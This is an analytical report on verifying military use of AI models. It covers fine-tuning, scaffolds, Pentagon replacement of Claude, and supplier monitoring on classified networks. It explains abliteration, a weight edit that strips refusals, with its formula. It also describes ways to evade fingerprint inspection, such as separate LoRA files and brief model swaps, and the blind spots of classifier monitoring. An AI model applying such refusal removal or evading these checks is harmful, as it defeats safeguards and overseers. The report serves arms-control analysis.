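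In a parallel case from medicine, *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) tested a model with 4 billion weights on questions from the US medical licensing exam. The fine-tuned version did significantly better than the general version with retrieval from textbook-style material. Retrieval did not significantly help either version, perhaps because such a small model makes poor use of the retrieved passages.

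*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 tactical scenarios based on conflicts since 1945. Recommendations from small models intended for portable devices broke the laws of war at rates approaching 70%, while those from the best closed models mostly complied. Compressing models to 4 bits per weight to fit on smaller hardware also sharply reduced performance. Having models reason explicitly before making a recommendation reduced violations and requires no retraining.

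Compressing a model changes the file that holds its weights, and therefore the file's fingerprint. An inspector who found a mismatch on a vehicle's computer would have to determine whether the owner had trained the model or only compressed it.

Retraining a small model is cheap. Park and colleagues used two or three Nvidia B200 chips at a time, totaling about 166 chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $5 per chip-hour, this would cost about $830, not counting data preparation and unsuccessful attempts. Some commercial models are also easy to fine-tune. Johansson and Riihonen note that on Microsoft's cloud this takes only a few calls to the service.

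The low cost weakens the objection that tuned models age quickly, since a force can repeat the training whenever a better small model appears. It also makes the training hard to monitor. Even at full speed, the three B200s would have performed fewer than $1.5 \times 10^{21}$ operations. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require approval only above $10^{22}$, so a run of this size would not need approval if inspectors counted it separately from the base model's training. The treaty would also allow up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, and three B200s are only about as powerful as seven H100s. Inspectors would probably miss the training, so they would have to find the resulting weights.

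### Exact output formats

A drone's software will reject a command with a missing field or a misspelled name. Fine-tuning on thousands of correct examples can teach a model the required format. *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026) tested models on a civilian task with strict rules, writing questions that clarify what a user wants. It compared small fine-tuned models with seven others, including GPT-5.6 Sol, that were given the rules in their prompts. The paper favors the small fine-tuned models, but the task is narrow and doesn't involve commands to machines.

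A scaffold can enforce many formats without training. It can block any next piece of text that would break the format, or check the finished output and ask again. If each attempt independently has a probability $v$ of being valid, the chance that $n$ attempts all fail is

$$(1-v)^n$$

With $v$ at 95% and three attempts, this is about 1 in 8,000, although a valid command can still be the wrong one.

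Military training can also make a model worse at following instructions. Park and colleagues' military model scored 71.0% on a general test of following requirements such as length and layout, compared with 76.3% for the standard Qwen3-8B. An armed force that retrained a model to add military knowledge might therefore need more checks on the format of its output.

*A Small Model Asks Better* trained its small models with LoRA, a common method that leaves the original weights unchanged and can store the changes in a small separate file. An operator could show an inspector the original file, with its fingerprint unchanged, and load the separate file later. So even if a military function depends on retraining, the file the inspector checks may contain no trace of it.

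### Refusals of lawful requests

Developers train commercial models to refuse requests that might help someone cause harm, and many military questions resemble such requests. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 221 realistic questions that US Army veterans wrote and expected models to refuse. DeepSeek R1 answered 67% of them, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 47%, Gemini 3 Flash 42% and GPT-5.2 4%.

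EdgeRunner 20B, a version of gpt-oss-20b trained on 1.6 million military records, answered 3.0% of the questions, the same share as the original model. The training left refusals almost unchanged, so a force that wants fewer of them needs to change something else.

FitzGerald and colleagues changed the weights directly with a method called abliteration. Software runs the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, then averages the model's internal activity for each set. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is a direction $\hat r$ associated with refusal. The software then removes that direction from each weight matrix $W$ that feeds into the model's internal state:

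$$W' = W - \hat r\,\hat r^{\top} W$$

This raised EdgeRunner 20B's answer rate from 3.0% to 69.5% and lowered its scores on other military tasks by an average of 2%. Raising the answer rate to 93% lowered those scores by 14%. FitzGerald and colleagues conclude that armed forces need a model designed for them from scratch, without training examples that teach these refusals. The researchers work for a company that sells military models, so they have an interest in that conclusion.

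Other questions produce far fewer refusals. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. No model refused more than 1.7% of them, and the best commercial models answered 95.4% correctly. The researchers removed violent wording to avoid triggering refusals, whereas the veterans chose questions likely to trigger them. The refusal rate in ordinary staff work probably lies between the two results.

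A low refusal rate can still disrupt an agent loop. If each call independently has a 1.7% chance of being refused, a task with 30 calls has a 60% chance of finishing without a refusal. After a refusal, the agent software could retry, reword the request or send it to another model.

None of those responses changes the weights, and neither does switching off a filter. Claude 4.5 Sonnet returned a blank answer to 13% of the veterans' questions. FitzGerald and colleagues attribute the blank answers to filters that run alongside the model, and they expect a supplier could remove these filters fairly easily for a military customer. In Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues' test, a filter cut off some of Claude Fable 5.1's planning briefs, and it might be equally easy to remove.

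### What the government versions change

Suppliers could make all these changes for a government customer, but they disclose little about which ones they have made. Claude Gov is the most likely to have different weights. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* says the models "refuse less" when they handle classified information and understand defense documents better. Anthropic's head of public-sector business calls them "custom-built" in Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025). Removing a filter would not help a model understand documents better, so these descriptions suggest further training, but they do not specify how much of the difference comes from training, filters or instructions.

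Anthropic's best-known restrictions on military use are in its contracts. Amodei (2026) says in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the company's contracts had never included mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Changing those terms would change what the Pentagon may do with Claude without altering the model's weights.

ChatGPT Mil appears to be mainly a different product built around a commercial model. DefenseScoop reports that it launched with GPT-5.4 Terra and that a source expected GPT-5.6 Terra soon. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* describes it as a "custom version of ChatGPT" that runs on government cloud infrastructure, with safeguards at the "model and platform level". Neowin's *OpenAI to deploy custom ChatGPT version for US military* adds that the safeguards are meant to support all lawful uses. A model-level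 safeguard could be a change to the weights, but it could also be the safety training that OpenAI's public models already have.

There is even less information about Grok for Government. The Pentagon statement in TechRadar's *Pentagon launches ChatGPT and Grok models for 'warfighter needs'* promises higher productivity in work such as market research and supply-chain management, but does not mention retraining. Fortune (2026) calls ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government "military versions", but a separate network, new features and different contract terms would justify that label without any retraining.

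### Tasks that appear to need retraining

| Task | Does retraining appear necessary? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Doctrine questions and staff documents, with a large model | No | GPT-5 did better than a small military-trained model; no test of a fine-tuned leading model |
| The same work on a laptop or vehicle | Often useful, and perhaps necessary where accuracy matters | Training beat retrieval for small models in military and medical tests |
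| Commands in an exact format | Usually not | Software can enforce the format; training may help small models |
| Requests that a model refuses | Only if the user can't change the filters, instructions or model | Answer rates ranged from 2% to 67% among public models |
| Radar, sonar and specialized images | Probably | Engineers often train vision models this way; no direct comparison with general models |

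Military use of large models in data centers therefore seems least likely to leave a trace in the weights. That includes the hypothetical strike-planning assistant, although these tests measure knowledge and refusals more than planning. Weight inspection is more likely to work on small models in vehicles and on models that interpret sensor data, but inspectors would have trouble reaching the machines that run them.

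### What a change in refusals would reveal

An inspector who had the original weights could probably recognize abliteration. It changes each altered matrix along a single direction, which would be unusual after ordinary fine-tuning. The inspector could also ask both models the same sensitive questions and compare the answers.

This would show that someone had reduced the refusals, but not why. FitzGerald and colleagues found the direction using general examples of harmful and harmless requests, so that step added no military data even to their military model. They also tested an abliterated version of Google's Gemma 3 12B that anyone can download and that its publisher made for general use. It answered 95.5% of the veterans' questions, compared with 41.8% for the original.

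Suppose that one in twenty copies of an open-weight model is in military use, and that half of the military copies and 5% of the civilian ones have reduced refusals. If an inspector finds a copy with reduced refusals, the probability that it is in military use is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.5}{0.05 \times 0.5 + 0.95 \times 0.05} \approx 34\%$$

The finding raises the probability from 5% to about a third, which might justify a closer look. It would be much weaker evidence of what a military user does with the model. Bomb-disposal teams, strike planners and medics who treat blast wounds all ask questions that a commercial model may refuse, so an armed force might give them all the same modified model.

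## How much depends on the base model, and how easily it can be replaced

Large commercial models in data centers are unlikely to carry traces of military training, but an agreement could still restrain the armed forces that use them by controlling which models they may run. This would work only if a weaker model limited the whole system and the stronger model were hard to replace. Supporters of weight inspection expect the base model to limit what any scaffold (the software and data built around it) can do. Supporters of system-level rules reply that the owner can keep the scaffold and load a different model.

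### The same model in two scaffolds

ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test in which a model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar environments by acting in them. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) also gives a standard-setup score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

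| | Standard setup | Setup adapted for OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | Unknown |

Claude outperformed Astra when both models used the standard setup, but Astra surpassed that result once it had software that suited it. An inspector who compared them only on the standard setup could easily have misjudged which model was the greater concern.

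Claude's score with the adapted setup is unknown, but it would help show how easily the base model can be replaced. If the setup also brought Claude close to 100%, it would be a better scaffold in general, and its owner could change models freely. If it did little for Claude, much of its value would come from fitting one supplier's models, and a customer who switched would have to redo the adaptation.

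Better models have probably raised scores on this test more than the adapted setup has. Leading models scored under 1% when the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, and 70–79% on the standard setup eight months later. The adapted setup then added about 30 points for Astra. It might have added almost nothing for the March models, so the two contributions are not entirely separate.

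Davidson and colleagues suggested in 2023 how to compare the two on one scale. Let $P(C)$ be the performance of a model trained with $C$ operations, and $P_s(C)$ its performance with some improvement $s$, such as better prompts or tools. The improvement is worth a factor $g$ in training computation if

$$P(gC) = P_s(C)$$

For most of the techniques surveyed, $g$ was more than 5, and for some more than 20. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would limit training to $10^{24}$ operations. A scaffold with a $g$ of 5 would let a model trained just below that limit perform like one trained with about $5 \times 10^{24}$ operations, slightly more than DeepSeek-R1 used.

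Those figures are now mainly of historical interest because they come from models that are weak by current standards. Each figure also applies to only one kind of task, and some of the techniques involved fine-tuning that used little computation. Developers rarely publish how much computation they use, so outsiders cannot easily calculate $g$ for a model like Astra. But the ARC-AGI-3 result suggests that models newer than those of 2023 can still gain a lot without retraining.

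Better evidence would come from experiments that change one part at a time. The US Department of Energy describes a test tool, Stormbreaker, that lets users vary the instructions, the tools or the environment and measure the effect, or make a scenario steadily harder until the model fails. Evaluators who did both could find out how hard a task has to be before a better scaffold stops helping.

### Different models on the same test

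The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can break into simulated computer networks without human help. Zero Energy, its hardest so far, imitates the network of a company that does sensitive research. Unlike earlier versions, it has no planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra got in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol got in on none, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

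Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, but it took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence of a high success rate, though a model that succeeds 78% of the time would still succeed in all 12 runs in about one of every 20 such sets.

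If AISI used the same scaffold for all three models, changing the model was enough to go from no successes to success on every attempt. It is unclear whether it did. The abstract of its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), says that all three models were tested on the same network with safeguards disabled, but does not mention the scaffold. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that, according to AISI, Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. Sol's failures therefore show how it performed with the software and budget it had, and it might do better with the best available.

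The token budget is part of the scaffold, since an operator can let the agent loop run longer without changing the weights. For this reason, AISI plots results on an easier network, The Last Ones, against the number of tokens each model used, up to 100 million. Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in that attack, and Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time, completed 16.

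A second group of tests, FrontierCyber, comes from Irregular, a security company that evaluates models for developers. In these tests, a model has to attack current, unmodified software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). Neither model solved any challenges in the hardest category.

Irregular's earlier *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports Sol's success rate with whichever scaffold worked best. This is the fairest way to test whether the model is what limits performance, because it gives the weaker model the best of the scaffolds tested. The later article uses the same version of the challenges for both models but doesn't describe the scaffolds, so some doubt remains here too. Still, two evaluators found a large gap between the same generations of model,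 and a poor choice of scaffold for Sol probably doesn't explain both results.

The gap was much smaller on simpler work. In Irregular's short, well-defined tasks, Sol succeeded 94% of the time at simulated network attacks and 85% at finding and exploiting flaws, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time at both. On tasks about evading detection, Sol scored 51% and Astra 52%. A better base model therefore helps most on long, difficult tasks and barely helps with some skills.

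AISI also observed the Astra models forming hypotheses and building or repairing their own tools, which it had not seen in these tests before. Such tools would normally be part of the scaffold, so an operator with a strong enough model may need to supply less software, and an inspector would find less of it in advance. This fits the hypothesis in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* that capable models will work out useful procedures for themselves.

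This evidence supports the claim that the base model limits what a system can do, at least on the hardest tasks, but it does not give an inspector a way to measure that limit. AISI describes its results as "a floor, not a ceiling", and any upper bound on capability estimated by inspecting weights must still include a margin for scaffolds that nobody has tried.

### A model trained without cyberattack material

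A developer can also try to lower the limit for one subject. The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it released in October 2026. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model scored 33%.

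The improvement over the previous model was therefore 57.5 points with the material and 48 without it, so the filtered model kept about five-sixths of the gain. Most of its hacking ability apparently came from general skills, such as programming and working through long tasks, that Moonshot would not want to remove. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's similar view that hacking ability increasingly emerges as a by-product of general progress.

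An inspector who reviewed Kimi's training record would correctly find that Moonshot had removed the obvious material, but would learn little from this about whether the model could help an attacker.

A user could also restore some of the missing knowledge by loading manuals and descriptions of past software flaws into a retrieval index, as attackers have tried to do with the Claude Code add-on that Google found. The weights have been public since November 4, so a user could also fine-tune them. Evaluators could measure how much retrieval restores by giving the filtered model an index of the removed documents and repeating the test. If most of the 9.5 points came back, filtering would mainly have removed facts, which are easy to resupply. If few did, it would have removed some skill that an index cannot replace.

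### What has to change when the model does

Engineers call a scaffold model-agnostic if it can work with models from several suppliers. The scaffold stores its instructions, records and list of tools in its own format, and a small program called an adapter translates each request into the format a supplier's model requires. To change models, the operator selects another adapter and leaves the databases, maps and weapons-planning software in place.

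Common formats such as the Model Context Protocol make the base model easier to replace, because a new model can receive the same list of tools as the old one. Hans and colleagues designed their training-scenario software to work with more than one model, and the Pentagon now offers several models on one portal.

The rest of the change takes longer. Someone has to get approval to run the new model at the right security level and agree on a contract with its supplier. Prompts refined for the old model may work less well with the new one, so engineers have to revise them. Then they have to test everything again, even if the new model is just as good on average.

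Suppose the old model completes a share $p_1$ of a staff's tasks and the new one a share $p_2$, and that they fail independently. The share of all tasks that used to work and now fail is

$$p_1(1-p_2)$$

If the old model and its replacement each complete 90% of 200 tasks, and their failures are independent, about 18 tasks that worked before will fail after the change, and about 18 that failed before will work. Real models tend to fail on some of the same hard tasks, so both numbers would usually be lower. But users would notice the new failures, and a planning staff would want to find them before relying on the new model.

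The software that stays in place when a model is replaced may matter more than the difference between two leading models. The official told Vincent that four hours of work on government systems took 20 minutes at home. The official was also using a different model at home, so the software may not account for the whole difference, but the official blamed the lack of agents and connections to other software on government systems.

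### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic was close to a natural experiment, because the military had to remove Anthropic's model from Maven and other systems while keeping the data, the users and most of the software.

Officials did not expect to replace Claude instantly. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) quotes a senior administration official in mid-February as saying there would "have to be an orderly replacement" if the Pentagon and Anthropic parted. The official also objected to negotiating over individual uses and to the possibility of Claude unexpectedly blocking some of them. On March 4 the Pentagon sent Anthropic a formal letter, and the military services began to act on the Pentagon's new policy at different speeds.

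The Marine Corps quickly ruled out using Claude in Maven. Colonel Arlon Smith, who directs its Project Dynamis, said on March 20 that the service would not use it there, as Rozouvan and Barton report in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*. Forces in the Iran campaign could not stop using Claude so easily. Washington Post sources cited by McNamee in Capital Brief said the military would keep using it there until a replacement was ready.

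In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). In July the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to remove all Anthropic products by September 1, according to a memo described in TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026).

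On September 10 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said Maven had changed models "months ago", without giving a more exact date. He expected the last 10% or so of the classified work to switch by the end of the month.

The BBC reported on October 5 that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude and other Anthropic products. According to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (Jeong, 2026), a South Korean summary of the BBC's report, the Pentagon had planned to stop using them by the end of August but ran about two months late because Claude was part of several systems. The length of the delay is uncertain, because October 5 is only five weeks after the end of August and TechNews describes the laboratory's September 1 deadline as earlier than the Pentagon's own.

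If "months ago" means at least two months, Maven changed models by about July 10, roughly four months after the March letter. The whole removal took about seven months. Maven was the most prominent use of Claude and was being used during a war, but it was not the last to change. Other systems, some of which belonged to contractors, apparently took longer. Replacing a model in one well-organized platform may be easier than finding every program that calls it.

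The Pentagon has not published any comparison of Maven's performance before and after the change, so we know that the staff could replace Claude but not what they lost or gained. Michael said Maven users preferred ChatGPT, but he was referring to newer versions of ChatGPT, and the Claude version they had used before may have been older. Some of the preference could therefore be for a newer model from any supplier.

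How easily Claude can be replaced also depends on how much it was doing. If Kevin Baker is right that its role in targeting was marginal, an easy replacement would be unsurprising and would tell us little about systems that rely on a model for most of their work. Agent Network, whose agents search for targets without being asked, could be harder to switch to another model. When an agent calls a model hundreds of times, small differences between models have many chances to affect the result.

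Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because any supplier might fall behind. The Pentagon's agreements with several AI companies in May were partly meant to fix this. They were intended to broaden the range of suppliers, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Remains Lone Holdout As Pentagon Signs Up Seven AI Firms* (2026), and Dawn's *Pentagon reaches agreements with top AI companies, but not Anthropic* also describes an opening for small defense startups. With several models approved for the same networks, the next replacement should be faster. A supplier that objects to a military use now has less influence than Anthropic had in February.

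### Controlling some models and not others

An agreement might cover only the most capable models, or only those from certain companies or countries. An armed force that lost its preferred model would then connect the best permitted one and adapt its scaffold. Let $w_1$ be the model it gives up, $s_1$ the scaffold it used, and $w_2$ the permitted replacement. With $C(w,s)$ again standing for performance, the agreement costs the force

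$$C(w_1,s_1) - \max_s C(w_2,s)$$

The second term is a maximum because the force can keep improving the scaffold while it uses the replacement. For ordinary staff work, the difference may be small. In Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues' planning test, the gap between the best open-weight model and the best model of any kind was within the margin of error. An agreement that barred only the leading closed models would hardly affect the strike-planning assistant if its work resembles that test.

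For difficult cyber operations, having a newer base model could be decisive. GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July, and AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so an armed force restricted to Sol would have been about four months behind. On Zero Energy, Sol failed every time, while Astra succeeded every time.

How long such an advantage lasts depends on how quickly permitted models catch up. In 2025, AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading ones on cyber tasks. The gap was smaller in a later comparison covering progress up to February 2026, but AISI cautions that this does not predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps. Leading developers can also catch up with one another. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached about the same level as Claude Mythos Preview in AISI's tests and became the second model to complete The Last Ones, so a rule that applied to Anthropic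 but not to OpenAI would have achieved little.

The same is true when a supplier sets the limits itself. When Anthropic kept its contract restrictions, the Pentagon turned to companies that accepted use for "all lawful purposes". An agreement to deny an armed force an ability would have to cover every model with that ability, whoever made the model. It would also have to be in place before anyone published the weights of such a model, because nobody can recall weights that armed forces have already downloaded.

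A state could also prepare to break the agreement without violating it. It could build and test a complete planning or hacking system on a permitted model, and keep an adapter ready for a barred one. Maven's replacement took months partly because officials had to choose and approve suppliers. A state that already held a copy of the barred weights could skip those steps and might switch models within hours.

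Occasional fingerprint checks would be a weak defense against temporary model swaps. If an inspector visits at a random time in each 30-day period and the operator loads a barred model for three of those days, there is a 10% chance that the visit happens while the barred model is loaded. The operator could then reload the permitted model, and the fingerprint would match again.

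## What suppliers can see of military use

An inspector who visits once a month can easily miss a model that an operator loads for three days. A company that runs a model for its customers receives every request they send, so its records could show even brief use and its purpose. Narayanan and Kapoor want hosting companies to watch for criminal misuse in this way. An arms control agreement could extend the idea by having suppliers report forbidden military uses to inspectors.

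Anthropic's detection of the GTG-1002 hackers is evidence that usage records can reveal a purpose that the weights do not. But those hackers used Anthropic's ordinary commercial service, whereas armed forces keep their secret work on separate networks. Two lawsuits in 2026 produced detailed evidence of how little Anthropic could see on those networks.

### What a supplier may hold

If the strike-planning assistant's model runs on the supplier's servers, the supplier receives every prompt, including the retrieved target records, and every tool call, so over a whole task it could read nearly all of the model's input. It would not learn which plan the commander chose, or whether any aircraft took off, unless someone entered that into the assistant.

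The supplier also has account data, such as who pays, when requests arrive and from which network address. It measures how much text each account sends and receives for billing. From these volumes, it can tell an agent that runs all night from an officer who drafts a few memos, but it can't tell whether an account is being used to plan strikes or relief operations.

How much of this a supplier keeps depends on its contracts. A customer may require the supplier to delete prompts immediately or never read them. If a contractor such as Palantir resells a model as part of its own platform, the developer's account records may name only the contractor and not the users.

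Microsoft's dealings with the Israeli military show how contracts can limit what a supplier can see on its own servers. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft had promised not to read customers' content, so it reviewed its own business records, such as financial statements and internal messages. The records supported parts of the reporting, including the use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. On September 25 Microsoft announced that it had disabled some services for a unit of the Israeli defense ministry.

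Microsoft had announced in May, after an earlier review, that it had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza. It added that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers. Microsoft could therefore use its records to confirm part of an allegation after journalists made it, but had not discovered the problem from those records itself. The case was mainly about stored recordings, so it is only indirect evidence about language models.

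### How automated review works

Suppliers can't have people read millions of prompts, so they use classifiers, programs (often smaller AI models) that score each prompt or answer for signs of forbidden use. If the score is high enough, the software can block the request or save it for a person to read. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene.

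False alarms are the main difficulty. Suppose a military service receives a million requests a day, of which 100 have a forbidden purpose. A classifier that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest will produce 90 correct flags and about 5,000 false ones. If each flag takes five minutes to read, the supplier will need 53 full-time reviewers. On a classified network, they will all need security clearances.

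Judging accounts instead of single requests helps. If false flags are independent, the chance that an innocent user who sends ten requests gets three or more flags is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{10}\binom{10}{k}\,0.005^k\,(0.995)^{10-k} \approx 0.000015$$

or about 1 in 70,000. A user who sent ten forbidden requests would almost certainly get at least three. In practice, false flags are not independent, because an officer who manages an ammunition depot might trigger the classifier all day.

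A classifier also finds only what its owner designed it to find. By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon permitted foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Strike planning that left the decision to a person would probably have been allowed, so a search for policy violations would not have flagged it. If an agreement banned strike planning, suppliers would need new classifiers based on the agreement's definitions. Even those might miss strike planning if a scaffold replaced military terms with civilian ones.

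### Three places to run the model

When the model runs in the supplier's own cloud, the scaffold sends each prompt to the supplier over a network. The supplier's software checks the account, scores the prompt, runs the model and records the exchange. If the supplier finds a forbidden use, it can suspend the account at once. The supplier sees the most under this arrangement, but its records can still identify the wrong user if someone has stolen an access key.

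For a classified or air-gapped cloud, the developer hands over a copy of the weights, and the cloud host or the armed force installs it on a closed network. Prompts, tool calls and logs stay on that network, as do the scores from any classifier running beside the model. The host's security-cleared staff can probably see how busy the machines are, and the developer may learn total usage from billing. Otherwise the developer depends on what the customer chooses to report.

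An armed force can download an open-weight model and run it on its own computers. The publisher may have a record of the download but receives no data from that copy afterwards.

| | Supplier's own cloud | Classified or air-gapped cloud | Open weights on the user's hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prompts and tool calls** | Supplier, unless the contract forbids it | Armed force, possibly the cloud host | Armed force |
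| **Users and volumes** | Supplier, but a reseller may hide the users | Cloud host; the developer may see totals | Armed force |
| **Results of automated review** | Supplier | Depends on the contract | No review unless the user adds it |
| **How the supplier can stop a use** | Suspend the account | Withhold the next version, or block requests if it runs the filters | None |

Reports on China suggest what outsiders can still learn about military use of open-weight models. Reuters reported in October 2025 that a dozen Chinese military tenders from that year mentioned DeepSeek and one mentioned Alibaba's Qwen models. The state-owned arms company Norinco had also presented a military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek. Tenders are evidence of what an armed force wants to buy, but they do not establish whether it put a model into service, how often it used the model or for which decisions. Outsiders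 would lose even this evidence if a state stopped publishing its tenders.

### What Anthropic could see on classified networks

The best evidence about classified networks comes from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, because each side had reason to challenge the other's account. In a memo of March 2, 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, warned that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". The Pentagon used the memo to justify designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred the company from supplying national security systems.

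Anthropic replied that it had no such power. Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs its public-sector business, gave the California court a sworn description of how the company supplies models to the military:

- Anthropic provides the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor and has no further part in deploying it.
- The installed model does not change on its own, and Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down.
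- To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model to replace the old one. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new model before they approve it.
- Anthropic cannot view the Pentagon's prompts.
- Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives prompts risk scores. Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot block anything.

The ban on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance therefore rested on the customer's promise, and Anthropic had no technical means to enforce it. In April the company told the federal appeals court in Washington that it could not manipulate Claude on classified networks, according to WJXT's *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* (2026). Axios reported that Anthropic said in the same filing that it had no "kill switch" and could not see how the military used Claude.

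The government then changed its argument. On March 17 Michael had declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A second declaration a week later dropped this claim and covered only the risk from new versions. Government lawyers later wrote that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern".

On August 27 Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled that the designation was unlawful and wrote that Anthropic "undisputedly lacks any such access", meaning that the government no longer contested the point. Lin did not send anyone to examine a classified network, and the evidence came from Anthropic, which benefited from appearing powerless. But the Pentagon and its contractors run those networks and could have produced evidence of a connection if they had found one. They produced none, which makes Ramasamy's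 account fairly convincing.

### The appeals court's ruling

On September 25 the appeals court upheld a separate designation, under a different law, by two votes to one. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Katsas concluded the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design.

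According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority answered the "kill switch" argument by saying that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot rely on AI that stays "trapped in amber".

The two decisions hardly conflict about access. Anthropic can have no access to an installed model and still determine what the next one will refuse to do. The judges disagreed about whether that influence over future models made the company a risk. Lin thought many defense software suppliers could hide unwanted functions in an update, and she saw no reason to expect sabotage from Anthropic in particular. The appeals majority held that the company's motives were irrelevant.

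This difference comes partly from the laws. Lin applied a law about an "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system, while the law in the appeals case covers "any person" who may "otherwise manipulate" a product. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition.

The judges disagreed more about the government's reasons. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing its views on AI. The appeals majority found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term.

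The appeals ruling may be overturned. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law covered deceptive acts and not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. A reversal would change the law on who counts as a risk but would probably not change the evidence about access.

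That evidence counts against suppliers being able to monitor military use. Anthropic can influence the next version of Claude, but this does not help it find out what the current version did. In June 2026, The Next Web reported that Amodei did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the Minab school strike, and said that a human makes the final decision. A company that cannot read the prompts would not be expected to know, so his not knowing is not evidence for or against Claude's involvement.

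Anthropic could still hear about military uses from other people. Michael objected that one of its executives had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an overseas operation. Anthropic gave the appeals court press reports that identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon the company had no objection to the use. Michael nevertheless cited the episode as a reason to distrust the company.

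Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December 2025 to call them in real time if it needed an exception to the two bans. The company would have learned of some of the most sensitive uses through such calls. Michael treated this as a demand for an "approval role" in military operations. His reaction suggests that a supplier that asks what the military is doing with its model may put its contracts at risk.

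### OpenAI's different terms

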